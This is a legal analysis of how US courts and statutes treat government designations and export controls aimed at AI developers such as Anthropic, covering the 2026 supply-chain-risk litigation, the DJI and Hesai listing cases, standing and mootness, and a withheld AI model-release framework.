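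Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. He said other departments review export license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. This is a reasonable defense of the order under section 744.22. It does not work under section 4817, where the interagency process comes earlier. The Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires that process and public comments.

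The government's best argument rests on the word "interim". A control that had to wait for public comments would be little use in an emergency, so Congress must have expected interim controls to come before some later step. That step seems to be publishing a rule, because the same sentence lets the Secretary act through interim controls or "by publishing additional regulations". An interim control would then cover the time between identifying a technology and publishing a rule on it. On that reading, Lutnick could act without a rule, but he had to identify the technology first.

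The department might reply that it started the process in 2018, when it asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But asking about an entire field is only a step toward identifying a technology within it. If that request were enough, the department could use a letter to control almost any software that uses machine learning.

### Can a rule about spies cover the whole world?

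Section 744.22 requires no interagency process, so the government may prefer to rely on it. The regulation defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. It covers the listed countries' services "wherever located" and addresses diversion as well as direct sales. For example, a GRU officer could open an account from Canada under a false name. Since Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were, officials could argue that every foreign account carried some risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis.

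But the same reasoning applies to anything useful that a company sells online. If the chance that a customer is secretly a spy were enough, BIS would not need a list of countries, and the words "specific exports" would mean nothing. The order also did not fit that theory very well, because Lutnick did not restrict American customers, and a spy can pretend to be an American as easily as a Canadian.

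The order also covered foreigners whose identity nobody doubted. The Next Web reported that the British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Under the regulation, BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a company suspected of supplying Russian military intelligence, but hardly for a British agency that tests AI for safety. If using a model counts as an export, a court might accept an order limited to accounts with some sign of a connection to a listed country. It would probably not accept this regulation as authority for a worldwide license requirement.

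### Legion's claims

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic could have sorted users by nationality. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under both IEEPA and ECRA, according to MLex.

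Legion argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). This seems correct, but it won't defeat the order by itself. Section 744.22 applies "in addition to" the license requirements for items that have an export classification, and it covers anything under the export regulations, whether or not BIS has given it one.

Legion also relies on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The exemption limits section 4817, one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited, because the Secretary may not use that section to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the exemption. The argument is therefore better than it first appears, although Lutnick did not cite IEEPA itself and Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack.

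Harvard Law Review mentions another possible defense, an exception for software that its owner has already widely disseminated. Anthropic had given a very large number of people access to Fable 5 but had not given anyone a copy. To use the exception, a challenger would have to argue that access amounts to dissemination. That argument is awkward to combine with the main objection that access releases nothing.

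### The order under the two doctrines

Congress exempted export controls from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so it is uncertain whether a court could hear these arguments. If one did, it would probably decide for itself what ECRA means, as *Loper Bright* requires in ordinary cases. The statute uses words such as "appropriate" to give the Secretary discretion over how strictly to control a technology, but nothing in section 4817 lets him decide what counts as an export or skip the process for identifying the technology.

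Under *Skidmore*, the department's view would carry little weight, because Lutnick's letter did not explain why remote use is an export and the department had said the opposite in three opinions. The Federal Communications Commission had also changed its mind several times before it lost the net neutrality case. Lutnick's position was in some ways worse, because the Commission had explained each change in a public order.

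*Loper Bright* is about statutes, however, and much of this dispute is about the department's own regulations. Courts may still defer to an agency's interpretation of those. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this deference but limited it to genuinely ambiguous regulations and to interpretations that reflect the agency's considered judgment. The Court also warned against deferring to a new interpretation that takes people by surprise, so a letter that contradicted published advice and took effect the same evening would be a poor candidate for deference.

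Three objections should therefore succeed without the major questions doctrine. First, on the best reading of the law, remote use of a model is not an export or a release, which defeats the order for nearly all customers under both provisions. Second, the lack of any identification process defeats the reliance on section 4817, even for the weights. Third, the order's worldwide scope exceeds what section 744.22 allows. The informational-materials objection could go either way, and the claim that weights are not technology would probably fail.

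The major questions doctrine would matter only if a court thought the export question was close. A challenger could then point to how new the power is and how far it would reach. Mayer Brown warns that any company with AI products in the cloud could face the same treatment.

But ECRA is a national security statute, and at most three justices seem willing to apply the major questions doctrine to such statutes. A company that failed to persuade the other six on the ordinary meaning of "export" could not count on the doctrine to win its case.

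The government had narrower options in June. It could have required a license to send the weights of either model to the countries listed in section 744.22. ECRA also lets the department restrict what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and BIS (2021) used that power to extend its regulations to such activities. This power does not depend on an export, so BIS could probably forbid Anthropic from providing a model to the GRU in any form, including over the internet. Neither option would have stopped a law firm's software developers in Canada from using Fable 5.

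The Remote Access Security Act, if enacted, would remove the main objection to an order like the one in June. BIS would still have to determine that foreigners' use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, and it would gain no power over American users. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Under current law that threat is weaker than it sounds, but a developer could confirm this only by defying an order and risking criminal penalties.

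## How courts have read the definitions in designation statutes

Most arguments about the June export order are predictions about how judges would rule, but judges have already ruled on an earlier designation of the same company, Anthropic. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes with similar definitions. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in California in August 2026 and losing in Washington a month later. In August, the Washington court had also decided two cases about a government list of Chinese military companies.

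### The dispute over two contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and attacks it by itself. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

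On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3 and was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract.

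The department invoked 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers defense procurement, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers federal agencies more generally. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### Who is an "adversary"?

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, to reduce a "supply chain risk". It defines this as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it.

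In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet this definition. Michael had argued in his memorandum that it did, because the contract terms gave the company an "operational veto" over the military. Lin answered that the statute targets covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She cited a 2010 Senate report about counterfeit and malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". That view can carry extra weight under *Loper Bright* because the department adopted it soon after the law passed.

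The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government did not dispute this, and by the summer it was arguing instead that the company might "poison" a future model. It cited Anthropic's hostile public statements and an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

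Lin found nothing connecting those facts to sabotage. Many suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that could make a supplier an adversary, the definition would place almost no limit on the secretary.

Lin held only that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by insisting on contract terms, even if the department stops trusting it as a result. She did not define the word or confine it to foreigners. An American company caught building a back door into a weapons system would present a different case.

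Lin also struck down Hegseth's order to military contractors, a part of the designation that would have been unlawful even if Anthropic had been a saboteur. Section 3252 allows the secretary to keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but not to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office. The government conceded that no statute supported the order.

### Deference to a prediction

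The government argued that predicting supply chain risks falls within the department's special expertise, so the court's review had to be "most deferential". Lin replied that the designation would fail even under maximum deference, because the department had no articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage.

She cited neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine, but her reasoning is consistent with *Loper Bright*. She decided for herself what conduct the definition covers, and was prepared to defer to the department only on how likely Anthropic was to engage in it. She rejected the department's prediction too, because its behavior contradicted it. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a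 deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive cybersecurity work.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin left the department free to do. It is a much weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur.

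### Rulings that did not depend on the definition

Anthropic won on several other grounds, any of which could have defeated the designation even if the company had met the definition.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement, and Michael's memorandum described its statements to the press as part of the risk. She also held that the Fifth Amendment's due process clause entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With notice, it could easily have corrected the department's mistake about whether Anthropic could access deployed models.

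The department had also skipped steps required by the statute and its own regulations. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote the one for this designation. Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the department had prepared its reasons one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

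The department could fix the procedural errors by getting an assessment from the right official and considering milder measures, and it could fix the due process violation by giving notice. These steps would not resolve the problem with the definition, because an open disagreement about contract terms would still not be a risk of sabotage.

### A similar definition and the opposite result

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress reused much of the older definition but changed some of its most important words.

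| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" |
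| Notice to the supplier first | No such requirement in the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Outside the definition | Within the definition |

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges found the question of what counts as a supply chain risk under section 4713 "novel and difficult". The court answered it on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and one colleague that the department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

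Katsas relied on how Anthropic builds its models. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work that government users requested. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation then under way. This left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

The wording explains part of the difference between the two courts. Under section 4713 the government did not have to show that Anthropic was anyone's adversary. "Manipulate" is also a more neutral word than "subvert", and courts usually assume that Congress has a reason for changing its language. But "sabotage" and "maliciously" appear in both definitions. A court could read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only similar acts of bad faith, much as the Supreme Court used the surrounding verbs to interpret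 "regulate" in the tariff case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The Supreme Court also distrusted a dictionary reading in *West Virginia*, but the power at stake there was much less ordinary than deciding what the military buys.

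The two courts also saw the facts differently. Katsas treated Claude's refusals as evidence of a risk. The record before Lin included one such episode, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use against the department, whereas Katsas emphasized the limits the company builds into the model.

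His approach could apply well beyond Anthropic. Leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If a refusal can count as manipulating a system's function, almost any frontier model might meet the definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling widens the definition and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. An agency would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. A later court could also limit the decision to its unusual facts, since few suppliers are in a dispute with the military about an ongoing operation.

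The wording of the statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The D.C. Circuit also accepted notice after the fact because the department had promptly given its reasons and then let Anthropic contest them. Its April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict.

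Both cases may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. They had not decided by November 20. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would agree to rehear it, because rulings in favor of the executive had not survived in three major cases in that court since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the boycott and the section 3252 designation, but the department may still exclude Claude under section 4713.

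### Matching a company to the Chinese military list

Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to some Energy Department grants and loans. One way to qualify is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The law defines a "military-civil fusion contributor" to include a company that knowingly receives Chinese government assistance through science and technology programs started by China's military planners.

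The drone manufacturer DJI challenged its January 2025 listing. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the challenge in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), issued on August 14, in which Judge Garcia's opinion addressed two parts of the definition separately. On government assistance, the secretary relied on a Chinese agency's recognition of DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centers enjoy. DJI objected that the article showed at most that the company was eligible for benefits, not that it received any. Courts review such findings for substantial evidence, a standard that is easy to meet, and the court thought the secretary could reasonably infer that a company would use the tax breaks it was eligible for, especially if it had long sought other subsidies.

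The other part was whether DJI "contributes" to China's defense industry. The statute may not require this, because it defines "military-civil fusion contributor" as a single phrase, and any company that receives the right kind of assistance might count automatically. A trial judge had rejected that reading in another company's case in 2025. In DJI's case both sides agreed that contribution was a separate requirement, so the appeals court assumed that it was, without deciding the question.

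The Chinese agency had recognized 1,636 such technology centers. If assistance alone were enough, a company with that status and an American business could be listed even if it made nothing of military value.

Assuming that contribution mattered, the ruling upholding the designation could not stand. The department had blacked out its entire explanation on this point except the heading, and the trial judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and evidence from other parts of the report. Under *Chenery*, the 1947 decision that lets agencies choose between rules and orders, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. Garcia noted that Congress had assigned the determination to the secretary. Courts therefore owed his factual findings considerable deference, but no one else could make a missing finding for him. The case went back to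 the trial court, which may now examine the classified explanation, and DJI stayed on the list.

DJI also objected that the secretary had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it alleged had the same Chinese status. An agency must explain why it departs from an earlier decision in a similar case, but the court rejected DJI's objection because the secretary had never considered those companies. The first developer to have a model designated would probably lose a similar argument about its competitors.

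### How Congress widened the criteria

Congress amended section 1260H in December 2024. The new definition of a contributor covers companies affiliated with the People's Liberation Army or with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. It also covers any company the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title in its industrial policy. At the same time, Congress required the secretary to publish his reasons for each listing and allowed him to show classified evidence to a judge in private.

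Some of these criteria are easier to dispute than others. A company either has the title of Single Champion or does not, so the secretary needs little evidence beyond the announcement. Affiliation is less definite. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), which involved an older version of the list, a federal judge blocked the designation of a Chinese phone maker. The department had cited the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence, and an award that the Chinese state had given its founder. The judge read "affiliated with" to require something close to common control and found that the evidence fell far short of that.

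The secretary used the wider criteria in June 2026, when he relisted DJI as a Single Champion and as an affiliate of several state bodies. Garcia would not assume that the new reasons were accurate or that they would be sufficient by themselves. Still, the amendment shows that Congress can widen a statutory definition, which an agency can't do. If the department had stretched the old definition to cover every Single Champion, a court would have asked whether that was the best reading. Once Congress wrote the term into the law, the remaining dispute was mostly about facts.

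### Notice before a listing

Four days after the DJI decision, the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, in *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). In an opinion by Judge Garcia, the court held that the secretary had violated due process by listing the company without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The court did not decide whether the secretary had misread section 1260H, as Hesai argued. The Constitution requires notice even if the secretary has read the statute correctly, although section 1260H does not expressly require any.

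Due process applies only if the government takes away a protected interest, and damage to reputation alone is not enough. Under the "stigma-plus" test, the company must also lose a legal right or be broadly shut out of its line of business. Hesai met the test because a listed company automatically loses the right to compete for certain federal contracts, and it did not have to name a contract it wanted. DJI had lost the same right but argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business, which was hard to show because it was the leading company in the drone market.

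The government argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China by moving assets or concealing their owners. Garcia accepted that specific evidence of this danger could justify delaying notice. But Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so notice of a second listing would have given it little new reason to hide anything. Garcia followed earlier decisions about foreign terrorist organizations, in which the same court had required notice despite the government's national security arguments. Hesai also did not have to prove that its response would have changed the secretary's mind.

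The court ruled for Hesai and told the secretary to give the company the process it was due, but left the designation in place in the meantime. Another Chinese company, WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drugmakers, has obtained an injunction against its listing.

Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later when she ruled for Anthropic. She saw no emergency that could justify acting before giving notice, because the department had used Claude under the same restrictions for years and controlled when it would deploy any new version. In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit accepted later notice under a statute that expressly allows an agency to delay notice for urgent reasons. That permission cannot override the Constitution, so the disagreement is about whether the situation was urgent.

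### Why a model is a different kind of target

All these statutes designate companies, and they define which companies qualify by their conduct or connections. A capability test for frontier models would instead depend on what a model can do. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but how capable a supplier's product is doesn't matter under section 3252. The definition could cover a crude program from a hostile supplier but would exclude an extremely dangerous model from a trusted one. The D.C. Circuit came closer to judging the model itself when it considered Claude's built-in restrictions, but it was concerned that Claude might do too little for the military. Most proposals to designate frontier models respond to the fear that a model is too capable.

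An agency that excludes a company also does not have to account for new versions of its products, because the company stays the same from one product to the next. Models change constantly, and Lin noted that Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace a deployed one rather than updating it like ordinary software. An agency that designated a model by name would need a rule for deciding whether its successor was the same model, or it would have to make a new finding for each release.

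The consequences differ too, because these designations mainly control what the government buys. The government has nearly as much freedom as any other customer to choose its suppliers, but Lin treated Hegseth's boycott as an exercise of sovereign power because it reached private business unrelated to federal contracts. By that reasoning, an order that stopped a developer from selling a model to the public would also be an exercise of sovereign power, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department would give an agency little help in defending it.

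The due process rulings may not fully apply to AI model designations either. "Chinese military company" and "supply chain risk" are damaging labels, but a developer might be proud to have its product on a list of frontier models. If the list had no legal effect, the developer would probably have no right to a hearing under *Hesai*. But if an agency called the model dangerous and barred it from federal contracts, the developer would have nearly as strong a claim as Hesai to see the evidence first.

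## When a court can hear the challenge at all

Anthropic, DJI and Hesai each got a ruling because its designation was still harming it when the judges decided and the law gave it a way to sue. No court ruled on the June export order. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine are rules for judges, so they restrain an agency only if a plaintiff entitled to sue brings a case the court can hear and the dispute lasts long enough for a judge to decide it.

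### Who can sue, and over what

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer an injury, that the government's action is the cause, and that a ruling in its favor would probably remedy the injury. A developer can easily show all three if an agency has ordered its model off the market.

Customers have to show a little more. The June order bound Anthropic, not Legion LegalTech, so Legion had to connect its loss to the government. Legion stressed in its complaint, quoted by TechRadar, that "Anthropic took no independent action" to cut off access and had only obeyed under threat of enforcement. That was probably enough, since Legion's loss was more direct than that of the fuel producers in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). The Supreme Court let those producers challenge emission rules that applied only to carmakers, because such rules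 predictably reduce fuel sales.

People who want an agency to designate a model have a much harder time getting into court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed an abortion drug lacked standing to challenge the government's looser rules for it, since they neither prescribed nor used it. A safety group that thought an agency had wrongly left a dangerous model off a list would have the same difficulty. Courts can therefore correct an agency that designates too many models more easily than one that designates too few.

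The APA also generally limits review to "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. Suppose that in April a department circulates a draft calling a model dangerous, and in May it orders the developer to stop selling the model. The developer can challenge the May order, but not the April draft, even if someone leaks the draft and customers leave. The developer doesn't have to wait for the department to enforce the order. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA had ordered a couple to restore their building lot as wetland, and the Court let them challenge the order before the agency sought fines for disobeying it.

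### What happened to the Legion suit

A federal court cannot decide a case that has become moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Legion sued on June 23, eleven days after the order, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. No court decided whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which is how Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described the issue in the case.

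Legion might have been able to keep the suit alive. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct must usually show that it is not reasonably likely to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make his case moot, because the government might relist him if he did the same things again. Lutnick had gone further and expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement.

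Courts also make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. The order lasted only 18 days, but Legion would also have had to show that another one was likely to affect it. The D.C. Circuit did decide DJI's case after the Defense Department relisted the company on new grounds, but DJI was still on the list and wanted to be removed. Legion had its access back, so it had little to gain by paying lawyers to argue about an order that no longer applied.

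### The export statute's exemption from the APA

If Legion had continued, it would have faced an exemption that has protected export officials for decades. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), at 50 U.S.C. 4821, excludes functions under ECRA from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5, which contain most of the APA. The Export Administration Act of 1979, in an older part of the Code, included almost the same list.

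Excluding section 553 removes the APA's notice-and-comment requirement. Excluding sections 701 to 706 removes the APA's right to judicial review, including arbitrary-and-capricious review and the command in section 706 on which the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright*. ECRA itself requires public comment before officials identify an emerging technology, but a company cannot use the APA to enforce that requirement.

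A challenger also loses the usual way to find out why the agency acted. In APA cases, the government has to submit the record behind its decision. It did so in Anthropic's California case, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described that record as "slim" in its first paragraph. No court has examined Lutnick's evidence about the jailbreak in this way.

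The exemption does not apply to civil penalties or to the rules against foreign boycotts. It also leaves section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, in force, so people can still request export records, although other laws may let officials withhold them.

An agency's choice of statute affects how closely a court will examine its action. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) like the one in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and the judges who blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 reviewed the Commerce Department's actions under the APA. If the department used IEEPA instead of ECRA to restrict foreign access to a model, it would need a national emergency declared by the president and would have to defend more of its decision in court.

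### What remains of the two doctrines

A company without an APA claim can still ask for ultra vires review, which is narrow, non-statutory and reserved for official action plainly outside legal authority. The classic example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Labor law barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board combined them without a vote, and the Supreme Court let the professionals sue even though the statute gave them no right to do so.

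In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court emphasized that such claims rarely succeed. The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas, and Texas and a landowner argued that federal law did not allow such a license. The Fifth Circuit agreed, relying partly on the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because only a party to the licensing proceeding could seek review, and neither challenger had become one. It did not decide whether the Commission had the power it claimed.

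The challengers also brought an ultra vires claim. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, said such a claim requires an agency to have acted entirely beyond its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. He compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a last-minute long throw in football that rarely succeeds. Ultra vires review is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court, as it had for parties to the Commission's proceedings.

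ECRA gives the recipient of an is-informed letter no comparable route, so a developer has a better claim to be heard than Texas did. The D.C. Circuit has considered ultra vires claims under ECRA, but the challengers lost. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the carrier argued that the department could not punish it for helping to export a forbidden item unless it knew what was in the package. The court thought ECRA at least did not plainly forbid the department's contrary reading. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company argued that ECRA did not allow export restrictions over human rights abuses, and for much the same reason it failed to get an injunction. Neither result depended on Chevron deference, so *Loper Bright* did not clearly undermine either.

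An ultra vires claim is much harder to win than a challenge under ordinary review. Suppose a judge thinks the best reading of "export" requires the developer to send someone a copy of the model, but finds the government's reading arguable. The developer wins under section 706 but probably loses on an ultra vires claim, because acting on an arguable reading is not a plain violation of the statute. The agency gets much of the benefit of deference even though the judge never accepts its interpretation.

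This changes which objections to the June order look strongest. In an ordinary case, the best objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. But ECRA does not expressly forbid the department to treat remote use as an export, so that objection fits the ultra vires test badly. The objection that officials did not first identify a technology fits better, because section 4817 allows controls only on identified technologies. The exemption for informational materials is worded as an express prohibition, but it is far from clear that a model counts as informational material. Even if both of these objections succeeded, the government could still rely on the regulation about foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick had also cited.

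There is a serious argument that courts should review more closely than this. The *Loper Bright* majority traced judges' duty to interpret the law to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), long before the APA. The Supreme Court returned the steel mills to their owners without relying on section 706. In the 2026 tariff case, it interpreted the emergency statute for itself even though the president, whom it does not treat as an "agency" under the APA, had imposed the tariffs. It would be odd for judges to decide the limits of a president's power to tax imports but not of a department's power to shut down a model.

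The argument works best against an order with almost no statutory basis, like the steel seizure. The tariff case is less helpful because the Court of International Trade had jurisdiction over the importers' claims. *NRC v. Texas*, decided a year after *Loper Bright*, shows that judges can interpret a statute independently and still require a challenger to prove a plain violation before they intervene.

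The major questions doctrine doesn't rest on the APA, so in principle it should still apply despite the exemption. A developer might argue that when Congress has not clearly granted a vast power, any use of that power is plainly unlawful. But *NRC v. Texas* requires a specific prohibition, and a lack of authorization doesn't amount to one.

Constitutional claims are a better way around the exemption. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring all review of them, and Anthropic has already won on free speech and due process grounds in California. But a plaintiff can't simply relabel a statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds his statutory authority does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Anthropic could argue that the June letter deprived it of notice and a chance to respond. Legion would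 have a weaker due process claim, because it lost access only when the government acted against its supplier.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The June 2 executive order is even harder to challenge because it does not formally require developers to do anything. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also lets developers that join the review help choose the "trusted partners" that will get a "covered frontier model" early.

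The government's 30 days of access come before the model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on October 1 could give officials access from September 1, but the order does not say when ordinary customers could have it. Just Security points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long early access can last, so a model could in theory remain limited to partners indefinitely.

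The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not sue under the order to hold officials to the 30-day limit. Section 5(c) would not bar a claim that an official broke some other law.

If the National Security Agency designates a model but the developer can still release it at any time, the designation has no legal consequences. It is therefore probably not final action, even though the agency has reached a decision. The president's order isn't reviewable under the APA either. A court might review the framework despite the word "voluntary" if officials treated it as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a guidance document for that reason, although the agency had called it nonbinding. The judges in that case could read the guidance, so it may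 be a weaker precedent where a court can't read the documents at issue.

Officials finished the framework on schedule at the end of July and briefed companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Smaller developers have complained. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

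Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text on August 7 and then sued for it. The group also wanted the list of trusted partners and any records identifying the framework's legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists 60 pages, all withheld. They include a seven-page framework dated July 31, which officials withheld partly as classified and partly as privileged.

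Keeping the framework secret could eventually hurt the government. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally may not hold a person to a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register but didn't, unless the person had actual notice of its terms. If officials penalized a small developer for ignoring the framework, the developer could use that provision, though companies that attended the briefings probably could not. Until officials penalize someone, a court has little to review.

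### Licensing in practice, or consent?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, makes the fullest case that the framework is really a licensing system. Conner concedes that no single step created one and argues from the sequence of events. Ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad launch. Conner uses the same description in his October article for the legal site Lawfare and adds another open question, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

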